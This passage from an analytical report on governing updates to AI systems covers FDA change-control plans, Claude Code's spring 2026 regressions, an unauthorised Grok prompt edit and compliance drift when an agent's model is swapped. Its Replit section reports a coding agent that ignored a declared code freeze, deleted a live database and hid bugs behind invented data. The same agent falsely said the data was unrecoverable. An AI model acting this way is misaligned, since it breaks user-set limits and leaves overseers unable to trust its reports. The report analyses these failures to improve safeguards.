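where S is sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the software detects, and z is a margin fixed in the plan. The comparison is with the original device and not with the latest version. If z were two percentage points and each update had to match only the version before it, five updates could lose ten points without failing a test.

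If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer releases it, updates the labelling and records the change, with no new submission. The FDA then supposes that the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer would need a new submission to advertise this, because the plan contained no tests for prediction. In another example, a manufacturer needs a new submission for a change that its plan includes, because it has to test the change against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

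A plan has to keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA recommends that it include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Software may install updates automatically, but the agency suggests limiting their range. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks having its product seized.

An authorised example is Apple's Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature 2.0, which analyses pulse data from an Apple Watch for signs of atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reports that Apple's plan lists software changes that define "the region of potential changes" to the algorithms, and includes a protocol for verifying and validating them. Apple therefore didn't have to specify a finished algorithm in advance. A claim to detect heart attacks would almost certainly need a new submission, because detecting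 them is outside the feature's intended use.

Few manufacturers have followed Apple. Researchers found predetermined change control plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The researchers suspect that there are unidentified barriers. Some manufacturers without a plan may not have intended to make significant changes.

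### Analysis: three changes to a credit agent

Suppose a software firm sells a European bank an agent that assesses applications for personal loans of up to €20,000. The firm rents the language model from another company. The agent reads payslips and bank statements, obtains a credit score and recommends approving or refusing the loan. A loan officer reviews every recommendation before the bank decides. The firm's conformity assessment covered this arrangement.

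No authority has ruled on such a case, so the answers below are analysis. They assume that the EU's high-risk rules already apply. The FDA doesn't regulate credit, so its test is only an analogy here.

| Change | Substantial modification under the EU AI Act? | Could an FDA-style plan cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Yes, if it affects compliance and the firm did not plan for it | Yes, if the plan specifies the upgrade and the tests |
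| Reworded prompt | Depends on which decisions it alters | Only for wording within set limits |
| Decisions without review | Probably, unless the firm had assessed this use from the start | Probably not, because the intended use changes |

The firm could plan for a new model version by setting tests in its original assessment. For example, when tested on 5,000 past applications, the updated agent might have to keep both the share of bad loans it recommends and the gap in approval rates between age groups within one percentage point of the original agent's figures. An FDA-style plan could use the same tests, but it would probably have to describe the upgrade more specifically, such as a move to the supplier's next release in the same series rather than to any later model.

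Suppose the agent used to ask applicants about gaps in employment, but the reworded prompt instructs it to treat a gap as a sign of unstable income. The agent starts recommending refusal for more parents who took time off with a child. CERRE proposes that guidance consider whether a change significantly affects bias, and by that criterion this edit could well be substantial. If the bank made the edit itself, it could become the provider and have to carry out the new assessment. An FDA-style plan might allow new wording for particular instructions, subject to the same tests, but permission to rewrite the whole prompt would be too vague.

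The officer's review was how the system met the requirement for human oversight, so letting the agent issue decisions without that review affects compliance. It also arguably changes the agent's purpose from advising to deciding. Accuracy tests could show no difference, because the agent's recommendations may stay the same. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every decision, so the firm could have assessed unreviewed decisions from the start, with other forms of oversight.

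The FDA's closest example is software that helps primary-care staff assess skin lesions. A version for patients to use on their own needs a new submission because it introduces risks that the plan did not address. The credit agent's output would likewise no longer go through a professional before reaching the person affected.

The changes are more dangerous together. A loan officer might have noticed the run of refusals for parents, but after the last change no officer sees them. Under the FDA's approach, the manufacturer assesses the impact of planned changes both separately and together, as the law firm Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains. The EU definition concerns a single change, so CERRE suggests that the Commission consider checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification. CERRE also wants most routine updates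 to stay outside the rules, which would suit Apple and Microsoft, two of the companies that gave its project support or input.

### When nobody can describe the update in advance

These plans work best when the company controls the change. The maker of the intensive-care monitor chooses its own training data and release date. But the firm behind the credit agent may learn of a model update only after the agent has used the updated model on real applications, and may never learn what the supplier changed. The firm cannot describe such a change in a plan or test it beforehand. If the supplier has withdrawn the old version, the firm cannot go back to it.

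The possible effects of an announced update are also hard to define in advance. Retraining the monitor on more heart signals mainly affects its alarms, though even then the FDA could imagine it gaining an unplanned ability. A new language model can change how the agent reads payslips, chooses tools and follows instructions in a single release.

The best reply is that a plan can limit what the agent does without describing how the model changed. The monitor's pass mark already works this way, since it is based on missed emergencies, not the model's internal workings. The credit firm can use a fixed model version, test the next one on past applications and switch only if it passes. Its contract can require the supplier to keep the old version available for six months. A check in the loan software can block anything above €20,000, whichever model is running. If a supplier won't offer fixed versions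 or notice of changes, the problem is the supplier's service rather than the rules, and the firm has a good reason not to use its model for credit decisions.

This is convincing for announced upgrades but less so for unannounced ones, because the firm still has to trust the supplier's version label and suppliers can't give advance notice of bugs. Tests also miss behaviour that their designers didn't think of.

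It is also unclear who would be responsible. A third party that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider, so on a literal reading, a model supplier could become the provider of hundreds of credit agents after one bad update. Legislators probably did not intend that. CERRE lists a change of the underlying model among the cases that guidance should clarify.

Until it does, the bank can rerun a set of test applications every day. If the results change more than they normally do between runs, the bank can send every recommendation back to loan officers. This requires the bank to still employ enough loan officers, which is another reason to be careful about letting the agent decide alone.

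## Claude Code in spring 2026: three changes that degraded an agent while its model stayed the same

A company that reruns its tests every day should test the whole agent, because a fault can arise in the software around an unchanged model. This happened in spring 2026 to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands. From early March, users complained that it was getting worse. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. Anthropic had lowered the default for how hard the model works, introduced a fault in how the runtime handles past reasoning, and added a line to the prompt limiting the length of the model's messages.

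Neither the models nor the API, the interface through which other companies use them, had changed, so the hourly probes that Chauvin and colleagues sent to model endpoints would have found nothing. By contrast, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributed the 2025 bugs to the company's infrastructure. The 2026 changes also affected Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent, and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the same runtime. A bank's agent built with the SDK could have had the same faults while the bank's inventory still listed the correct model.

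### A lower default for effort

Claude Code has a setting called effort, which trades speed for quality. When Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model in February, it set the default to high. Some users then found the model reasoned so long that the screen appeared to freeze. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6.

Effort affects how long the model reasons, and also how many files the agent reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before it checks back with the user (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*). If asked to rename a function, an agent at high effort might search the whole project for code that uses it, while at medium effort it might correct only the open file.

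Anthropic had tested the change and found that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and made users' allowances last longer. It decided the trade was worthwhile and explained it in a dialog box. But as with the refund agent, a small drop in the average can include a large drop on a few tasks. If success falls from 60% to 40% on only the hardest tenth of tasks, the average falls by two points, but the success rate for a programmer who mainly gives the agent those tasks falls by nearly twenty.

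Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a startup notice and an effort selector to show them they could raise the setting, but most stayed on medium. On 7 April the company restored high effort as the default, and it now calls the March decision the wrong trade-off.

Medium effort can be a reasonable default. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, uses it, and in Anthropic's tests it matched or beat Opus 5 at high effort on coding and knowledge work, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5*. But an application that doesn't set an effort level will drop from high to medium when its owner switches it from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, with no change to its code. An inventory should therefore record the effort level along with the model, even when the owner has accepted the default.

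### A caching change that kept erasing the agent's reasons

The runtime sends the model the session's history with each request. That history normally includes the model's earlier reasoning, so the model can take account of why it made each edit and tool call. Processing a long history takes a lot of computation, so Anthropic keeps a processed copy, or cache, to reuse when requests follow one another closely. It deletes the copy after a period of inactivity, and the next request then has to process the whole history again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team. If a user leaves a session of 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for an hour, the next message alone uses up a significant part of the user's allowance.

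On 26 March Anthropic tried to make sessions that had been idle for more than an hour cheaper and faster to resume. The runtime was supposed to remove the old reasoning once and then go back to sending the full reasoning history. Because of a bug, it removed reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block.

A hypothetical session shows how this could lead to a strange edit:

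1. A programmer asks the agent to correct the rounding on invoices. The agent finds that the build process generates the invoice file from a template and would overwrite any direct edit. It therefore edits the template, and the programmer goes to lunch.
2. Ninety minutes later, the programmer asks for the same correction to credit notes. The runtime removes the old reasoning, as Anthropic intended. The history still contains the edit to the template but no longer the reason for it, so the agent has to work out again that these files are generated.
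3. The programmer asks for a test, and the agent's latest reasoning is now about testing.
4. The programmer reports that receipts are still wrong. A correct runtime would send the reasoning from both steps 2 and 3, but the faulty one sends only the part about testing. With nothing left to explain why it used the template, the agent edits the generated receipt file, and the next build erases the correction.

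If the agent had instead investigated the files a third time, the programmer would have seen repetition. Users reported both kinds of behaviour, along with forgetfulness. The fault was worse if a user sent a message while the agent was using a tool. The message started a new turn, so the runtime discarded even the reasoning behind the step in progress. The agent might then receive the contents of a file without the reasoning that had led it to open the file.

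The repeated deletions also made later requests miss the cache, so a change meant to reduce processing increased it. Anthropic believes these cache misses explain why some users ran through their allowances faster than expected. The falling rate of cache matches would have been a useful warning, because it is easier to measure than a decline in code quality.

The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, tests of individual components and of the whole system, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case, are ordinary for some users. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted eleven open on one computer and estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in new sessions.

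Even a test of an idle session could have missed the bug if it stopped after one request, because the correct and faulty versions both remove old reasoning from the first request after the break. The test had to continue for several more turns. It could then have checked that the reasoning from each new turn was still in the next request, without anyone grading the agent's code.

Anthropic fixed the bug, which affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, on 10 April. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic's real aim had been to cut its costs and that faster responses were an excuse. Whatever the motive, Anthropic needed to test how well the agent coped without its earlier reasons, because even the intended version would have removed them once, as in step 2.

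### The 25-word limit and how ablation exposed it

The third change was a length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt while preparing to release Opus 4.7. The model tends to write at length, which helps it with hard problems but uses more tokens. The new instruction told it to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic released the prompt with Opus 4.7 on 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing in which its chosen evaluations showed no decline.

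Anthropic doesn't explain exactly how the limit hurt the agent's code. A likely reason is that an agent uses the text between tool calls to state what it has found and what it will do next. In 25 words, it can report that a test failed but may not have room to list the two possible causes it still has to check.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran more ablations. An ablation removes one part of a system and measures what changes. For line i of a prompt, the calculation is:

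effect of removing line i = score without line i − score with the full prompt

A positive result means the agent does better without the line. Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations than before, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. On 20 April, Anthropic removed the instruction, which had also affected Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic did not give the size of that evaluation, which matters for a difference this small. If an agent solves about 70% of 500 tasks, the difference between two separate runs has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, so a three-point drop could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 4,200 tasks, though usually fewer if both prompts are tested on the same tasks. Anthropic also looked at several evaluations, which makes it more likely that at least one would fall by chance. The drop is more believable because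 it appeared in two models. Restoring the earlier prompt had little downside, so Anthropic didn't need to be certain that the drop was real.

Removing one line at a time can also miss harmful lines when two of them cause the same damage. Suppose an agent scores 80% with neither of two instructions to be brief, and 77% with either or both. Removing either one leaves the score at 77%, so each line looks harmless. Testing every pair would reveal the problem, but a prompt of 40 lines has 780 pairs.

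This was a practical concern for Claude Code, because Anthropic found that the length limit had caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. InfoQ reports that after 20 April a user still found instructions telling the agent to be brief, and that the user's agent improved with a script that countered them. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. One user's impression is weak evidence, and the phrases the user quoted differ from the line Anthropic said it had removed. Still, overlapping instructions would explain the report.

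### Why the cause took weeks to find

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general and inconsistent decline.

| Dates in 2026 | Changes in force | Users exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Medium effort | Those who kept the default |
| 26 March to 6 April | Medium effort and the caching fault | Those who kept the default, and those who resumed idle sessions |
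| 7 to 9 April | Caching fault | Those who resumed idle sessions |
| 10 to 15 April | None of the three | None |
| 16 to 20 April | Length limits | Users of all three models |

A programmer who chose high effort and opened a new session for every job might have noticed nothing until 16 April. Another who kept the default effort setting and left sessions open overnight could have had trouble from early March. The second programmer's agent would still have been forgetful after Anthropic restored high effort as the default on 7 April, so the programmer could reasonably have concluded that effort wasn't the cause.

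The complaints gave few clues to the cause. In Mint's *Did Anthropic 'dumb down' Claude Code?*, one user found the agent slow, another found it superficial, and a third suspected that it failed when a long session mixed different tasks. Anthropic started investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the agent reproduced the problems.

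Many Anthropic staff were using a version of Claude Code built for testing new features instead of the public one. Two unrelated experiments made the caching fault even harder to reproduce. One, run only inside Anthropic, involved how its servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions, so engineers could miss it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

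Stella Laurenzo, who directs AI work at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions. Cases in which the agent gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for needless permission rose from zero in early March to about ten a day, TechRadar reported. The average number of times it read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2, according to Claw Times, citing The Register. These measures of planning and tool selection showed a clear change while Anthropic's own evaluations had not yet reproduced users' complaints.

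The analysis was less successful at finding the cause. It linked the decline to a February update that hid the model's reasoning from users. Cherny, posting as bcherny, replied that the update changed only how the reasoning was displayed. Early stopping began to rise around 8 March, which fits the change in effort four days earlier much better than it fits the caching fault.

Even so, Anthropic's three changes may not explain everything in the logs. The introduction to *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, in a copy of the analysis posted by benvanik (2026), says that quality had already begun to decline in February. It also says that Claude wrote the analysis and that most of the January logs, which would have made the best baseline, were gone.

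If each trace in the logs had included the effort level, the Claude Code version, a fingerprint of the prompt and any experiments that applied to the session, Laurenzo's team could have compared sessions with and without each change. Without such records, only Anthropic could connect the symptoms to the changes. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises the company for taking seven weeks to explain, and argues that developers need information during an incident as well as afterwards. This is especially true of automated work, where people may not notice a poor result until later tasks have used it.

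### Whether the remedies fit the causes

Anthropic's remedies address the prompt change best. The company promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, to continue its ablations and to make prompt changes easier to audit. It also told its engineers to apply instructions written for one model only to that model. This rule would have kept the length limits, which Anthropic wrote for Opus 4.7, from reaching the two older models.

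For the caching fault, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version and that its automated code reviewer would see more of the related code. It had already run the reviewer on the faulty changes again with the related code available, and Opus 4.7 found the bug while Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, which the engineers already knew about, and Anthropic didn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises. Wider use of the public version would help less than it seems, because the display experiment had hidden the fault in that version too.

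Anthropic also promised broader tests, gradual release and a waiting period for any change that could trade off against intelligence, which would include a lower effort setting. Its tests had already found a loss from the lower setting, but Anthropic did not have a good idea of how much users would mind. It could have learned this from a gradual release before everyone got the new default.

The caching change might have escaped this rule because its engineers regarded it as an efficiency improvement. A safer trigger for testing would depend on what a change affects rather than its purpose. Any change to the text the model receives would then need the full tests, even if it was meant only to save money.

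By July, Anthropic had put some of the remedies into practice. Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team described them in an interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). A designated owner must approve every change to the prompt, and different models receive different prompts. After an incident, the team adds the code that caused it to the tests for its automated reviewer. Asked whether the team could be sure that a prompt edit was an improvement, Wu said, "We don't have complete confidence". The team was still building tests for behaviour that annoys users, such as stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue.

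Two of the practices in the interview leave some of the spring's risks in place. Anthropic still gives new features to its staff first, so at least some staff must be using something other than the public version. The team has also stopped having people review certain less central changes, once the automated reviewer was catching 100% of the issues in the files concerned. That figure can count only issues that somebody has found, so the caching fault would not have lowered it until early April.

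Anthropic soon had a large change to assess with its new tests. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's prompt for its newest models with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Staff had found instructions in the prompt that conflicted with users' requests, so a shorter prompt may well be better. But the earlier length limits had also passed every evaluation Anthropic ran before releasing them, so the July result deserves more trust only to the extent that the evaluations have improved.

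Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) reports that Anthropic engineers made more than 3,000 changes to the claude.ai website and desktop app over two weeks in August, without a rollback or an incident that affected customers. They put risky changes behind switches and tried the riskiest on employees first. The work did not involve Claude Code, and it was on speed, which is much easier to measure than the quality of an agent's decisions. It shows that Anthropic can make many changes quickly and still release them gradually, but a subtle loss of quality might not have counted as an incident.

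Faults still reach users. In November Anthropic offered subscribers free resets after fixing errors that had charged some of them for too much usage, according to Exame's *Reset de uso do Claude* (2026). The company did not disclose how long the errors had lasted or how many accounts they affected. The caching fault in spring had also caused excess usage, but Anthropic has not published the cause of the later errors, so outsiders can't tell whether the two cases are related.

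### An unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt

Anthropic's prompt change went through its normal process, which did not catch the harm. At the AI company xAI, someone made an unauthorised prompt edit that bypassed the review process for such changes, according to a company statement quoted by VentureBeat. The edit, made early on 14 May 2025, directed Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then produced politically charged answers about "white genocide", and xAI restored the earlier prompt, The Decoder reported.

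xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when it blamed a former OpenAI employee for an earlier edit. The company's account is the main evidence in both cases. If it is accurate, one person could change what Grok told the public without anyone else's approval, and did so after the company had already had one warning.

Better evaluations would not have solved this, because an edit that avoids review can also avoid the tests. Stricter limits on who could edit the prompt would not have stopped Anthropic's 25-word rule, which had the necessary approval. An organisation therefore needs both controls, and a record of who made each edit helps it tell which one failed.

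xAI promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to IT-Online. Publication would meet one complaint about Claude Code, whose users objected that Anthropic could change the prompt without telling them. In July 2026 Willison still had to intercept Claude Code's network traffic to read its prompts, because Anthropic did not publish them.

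A published prompt is useful only if it is the one the chatbot is using. An employee who can bypass the review could change the live prompt without changing the public copy. To prevent that, the software that runs the chatbot would have to compare the prompt's fingerprint with that of the last approved version and refuse to load the prompt if they differ.

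## Replit in July 2025: a code freeze that the agent's permissions did not enforce

A fingerprint check can confirm that an agent received the approved instructions without ensuring that the agent follows them. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change a system. The customer, Jason Lemkin, had declared the freeze in his chat with the agent. This changed the policy, but the agent kept its access to the database.

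### Nine days of work and a deleted database

Replit lets people build and publish apps by describing them to an agent, a practice known as vibe coding. Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using Replit to build an app around a database of business contacts. Most of what is public about the incident comes from Lemkin's daily posts on X.

Lemkin's early posts were enthusiastic. By 17 July, Lemkin was complaining that the agent hid bugs behind invented data and reports, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Lemkin had also told the agent to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". In an 18 July post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, Lemkin wrote that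 the agent kept ignoring code freezes, that despite this the two of them had rewritten the app's core pages the day before, and that the agent had then deleted the live production database.

The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's own account. The agent had also created a separate database of 4,000 fictional people, which was not lost. SaaStr says Lemkin gave eleven warnings about the freeze in capital letters, but The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) mentions the eleven warnings after the story of the fictional people, so it isn't clear which instruction Lemkin had repeated.

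Lemkin asked the agent for an explanation and posted screenshots of its replies. According to the replies, the agent had run database commands without permission and had "panicked" when some queries came back empty. Many news outlets reported the panic as the cause, but the replies are weak evidence of it because a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action without any record of what led to it. The replies also described the damage as "months of work", although Lemkin had been building the app for nine days.

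The best evidence for the deletion is an admission by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who had reason to deny a false story. On 20 July, he wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. He also promised a refund and a postmortem, NDTV reported. Replit does not appear to have published the postmortem, and there seems to be no full public trace or independent investigation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* collects press coverage and describes the deletion as having "reportedly" happened.

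The deletion is well established, but the exact command, the model version and the timing of the freeze are not. The timing matters because Lemkin and the agent rewrote pages on a day when Lemkin was also declaring freezes. Lemkin must have allowed some changes, and a trace would show whether the freeze was back in force when the agent deleted the data. A trace would also help rule out other causes, such as Replit's upgrade a week earlier to the way its agent calls several tools, described in Replit's *July 11, 2025* (2025). Nothing public links that upgrade to the deletion.

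### What the agent told Lemkin about recovery

The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback function could not restore a database. Lemkin tried the function anyway, and it worked.

Replit had offered this kind of recovery for about two months. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) explains that each checkpoint in an app's history covered the database as well as the code. Neon, which then hosted Replit's databases, kept a record of all changes to the data, typically for up to seven days. To roll back, Replit replaced the current database with a copy from Neon of the database as it stood at the checkpoint. Lemkin was well within the seven days, but recovery could have become impossible if he had believed the agent and waited another week.

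Replit also told users in its quick-start guide that a rollback reverses database changes, as The Stack pointed out in a sceptical article about Lemkin's trust in the agent. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's answer. Masad said the agent gave that answer because it had no access to the right internal documents.

Some later records get the outcome wrong. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss". Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says Replit recovered it. A bank that used the OECD summary to judge how serious such incidents are would overstate the damage and overlook the agent's false answer about the rollback, which nearly stopped Lemkin from trying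 it.

### Why the freeze did not limit the agent's access

Replit hasn't published the commands involved, but an agent of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. The user types "no more changes", and the runtime adds the message to the history of the conversation.
2. The model receives the history and produces either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as a command to delete rows from a table.
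3. The runtime sends the command to the database with the login it holds for the app.
4. The database checks whether that login may delete rows. If it may, the rows are gone.

The freeze could influence only the second step. The database's check in the fourth step depends on the login, which Lemkin's message did not change.

A stated policy is a rule that an agent receives as text, and an enforced permission is a limit that other software applies whatever the agent attempts. A stated policy makes a forbidden action less likely. Suppose an agent runs n commands, and each has a probability p of breaking the freeze, independently of the others. Then

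P(at least one violation) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each command has a one in a thousand chance of breaking the freeze, an agent that runs 1,000 commands has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once. If repeating the instruction in capital letters cut the chance per command to one in ten thousand, the overall chance would still be about 10%. These numbers are invented, but Lemkin reported about a hundred hours of work with the agent, enough time for a great many commands. If the agent had a read-only login, the database would refuse every attempt to delete data, and its logs of those refusals would give an early warning.

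A refund limit that exists only in the prompt has the same weakness as the code freeze. A new instruction may also reach the model too late, after the agent has sent the command. Researchers have examined this problem in controlled tests.

Locking the code would not have been enough to enforce Lemkin's freeze, because an agent that could not edit any files could still have emptied the database. Removing the agent's right to delete rows might not have been enough either. In PostgreSQL, the database system that Replit uses, a login that owns a table can still drop the whole table after losing that right. The freeze also allowed changes with explicit permission, so the software would have needed an approval step that the agent could not complete by itself. One proposal for validating agents builds enforced steps of this kind into the software from the start.

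Rollback can also erase a freeze that exists only in conversation. According to Soto, restoring a checkpoint returns the agent's memory to that moment. If the user declared the freeze after the checkpoint, rolling back to recover the data removes the freeze, and the user has to declare it again.

Lemkin had no practical way to enforce the freeze. SaaStr's account describes enforcement as impossible within Replit's architecture, and The Register reports that on 20 July the agent broke another freeze seconds after Lemkin posted about the problem. SaaStr accepts some blame for not realising that the preview and the live app used the same database. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that organisations should enforce the controls professional developers already know, which is good advice for a company with developers. But most of the responsibility seems to lie with Replit,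 which advertised its service to people who can't code, as "the safest place for vibe coding", and gave the agent write access to their live data. Replit had also announced separate development and production databases before the incident, according to a summary of its blog by Plushcap, so it knew that the shared database needed fixing.

### What Replit changed, and what each change would need retested

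Masad announced the main remedies within days. They change different parts of the agent's configuration, so each calls for different tests.

| Remedy | Kind of change | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases | Narrower authority | Attempts to delete live data from a development session, and every other route by which a change can reach production |
| Broader checkpoints and one-click restore | Runtime | A full restore after a deliberate deletion, comparing the records before and after |
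| Access to Replit's documentation | Tools and information | The agent's answers about recovery, compared with what a restore actually does |
| Planning-only mode | Narrower authority if software blocks changes; otherwise a stated policy | Requests for changes while the agent is planning, and the point at which approval lets it build |

Separating the databases is the most important of these because it removes the access that made the deletion possible. The change took time to reach everyone and was still in beta on 24 July, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. In a thread on Replit's forum, *Development Database*, a user noticed that the database with live customer data was now labelled "Development" and that there was no production database beside it. Another user replied that Replit had so far changed only the interface. This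 is risky because an owner who trusts the label might let the agent delete "test" data that customers depend on. An owner could check by adding a marked record to the development database and seeing whether it appears in the live app.

Another gap was that a copy of an older Replit app kept the original's database login, so an agent working on the copy could have changed the original's data. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

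According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. But when the user publishes the app, Replit updates the production database to match any changes the agent has made to the structure of the development database. Suppose the agent renames a column from "phone" to "mobile". If the user doesn't confirm that this is a rename, publishing deletes the old column and every customer's phone number in it. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a trial on a copy of production and waits for the user's approval. That approval is now the last safeguard, and the user may not know what a column is, so Replit should test whether such users understand the warning.

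The restriction also applies only to the database that Replit manages. According to the documentation, an app may use an outside database instead, with its login among the app's stored secrets. Anyone who validates the agent has to check what that login allows.

An agent's authority can widen again after such a fix. In February 2026 the agent gained read-only access to the logs of published apps so that it could find errors in real use, according to Replit (2026). Those logs may contain customers' personal details or text that an outsider wrote to mislead the agent. A test of whether the agent can delete records would not cover either risk.

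The restore function needs new tests for a different reason. Since December 2025, new development databases have run on Replit's own system instead of Neon's, and Replit is moving older ones to it automatically when their owners open the app. Replit still promises that checkpoints include connected databases. But Lemkin's recovery relied on Neon's record of changes, so it is no longer evidence that a restore will work. Owners may not realise that they need to test restores again, because the app looks the same.

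According to Replit (2025), the agent had access to Replit's documentation by 1 August 2025. This access should make the agent less likely to give a false answer about rollback. A business still needs its own tested recovery instructions, because the agent may misread the documentation or fail to consult it.

Replit (2025) introduced Plan mode on 5 September. According to Replit's *Plan Mode*, the agent can discuss and outline work without changing code or data, and it starts building once the user approves the plan. SaaStr welcomed the idea but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. That doubt is reasonable because Plan mode covers a conversation only while the user has it switched on, whereas a freeze has to apply to every session and background task until someone lifts it. Replit also doesn't explain on its pages whether software removes the agent's editing tools in Plan mode or the prompt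 only contains an instruction not to use them.

By November 2026, Replit's documentation had become inconsistent. One page still described a Plan switch. According to another, the agent can plan "without a separate mode", and users who want a plan without implementation should state this explicitly. If the second page shows where the product is heading, a request to leave the code alone would again be a stated policy that the agent's permissions do not enforce. The production database would still be protected, because that protection doesn't depend on the mode.

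Lemkin kept using the service and, according to SaaStr, went on to build more than ten production apps with agents like Replit's.

### A similar deletion with a better record

Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a comparable incident with better evidence. A coding agent found the login for a production database in a stray settings file on a developer's computer and wiped the database. Nobody had meant to give the agent that authority, but, as in Lemkin's case, its access allowed more than was intended. The session transcript contained the exact command, although the agent's notes described the operation as read-only. This is also a single account, but the investigators could compare the transcript with the database's system tables instead of relying on the agent's later explanation.

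Some agents let users enforce a limit instead of only stating it. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code has settings that require it to ask before taking certain actions, but that some programmers let it decide more for itself to save time. An inventory entry for such an agent should include its approval settings and the logins it can access, and a change to either should trigger a review.

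## Replacing the model under an unchanged agent: experiments on behavioural drift

When an owner replaces the model behind an agent, software-enforced limits stay in place, but the new model may make different choices within them. Owners usually give the new model the old instructions and memory and expect the agent to behave as before. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* by replacing only the model.

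### The same persona and memory on three models

In the experiments, an agent is defined as A = (M, Σ, P), where M is the language model, Σ is the text the owner adds to it, such as a persona and notes on past work, and P is the task with its rules. A model transition replaces M and keeps Σ and P.

The researchers chose three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) from different developers: Gemma 4, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. They drew 96 test cases from PACT, a benchmark of workplace compliance decisions, using eight versions of one scenario from each of 12 regulated domains. Each version combined one of four pressure conditions (no pressure, urgency, a manager's demand, or an argument that the rule doesn't apply) with either the rules alone or the rules plus an explicit order to comply.

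Each run had three turns:

1. The researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure.
2. They gave it the scenario and a list of options, some of which the benchmark marks as compliant.
3. They challenged its choice and recorded its final decision.

Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the agent's stated commitment from 1 to 5 and identified the option it had chosen.

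Every model ran under four conditions. In the baseline, the agent had a persona that treated rules as non-negotiable and a memory of three occasions when it had refused to cut corners. A reload condition repeated the baseline in a fresh session to measure ordinary variation. A "naked" condition removed the persona and memory but kept the rules of the task. An "anchored" condition added a note telling the agent that its backend had changed and that it should hold to its principles. With three models, four conditions, 96 cases and five runs of each case, the experiment had 5,760 runs.

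| Model | Compliance with persona and memory | Compliance without them | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 97.1% | 91.2% | +5.8 (3.3 to 8.7) |
| DeepSeek | 94.5% | about 93.3% | +1.2 (−2.1 to 4.8) |
| GLM | 93.8% | about 94.0% | −0.2 (−2.9 to 2.3) |

When the researchers reloaded the same agent, its compliance rate changed by less than one point, and all three intervals included zero. Two of the three model swaps changed it by more.

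| Models compared | Difference in compliance, points | 95% interval |
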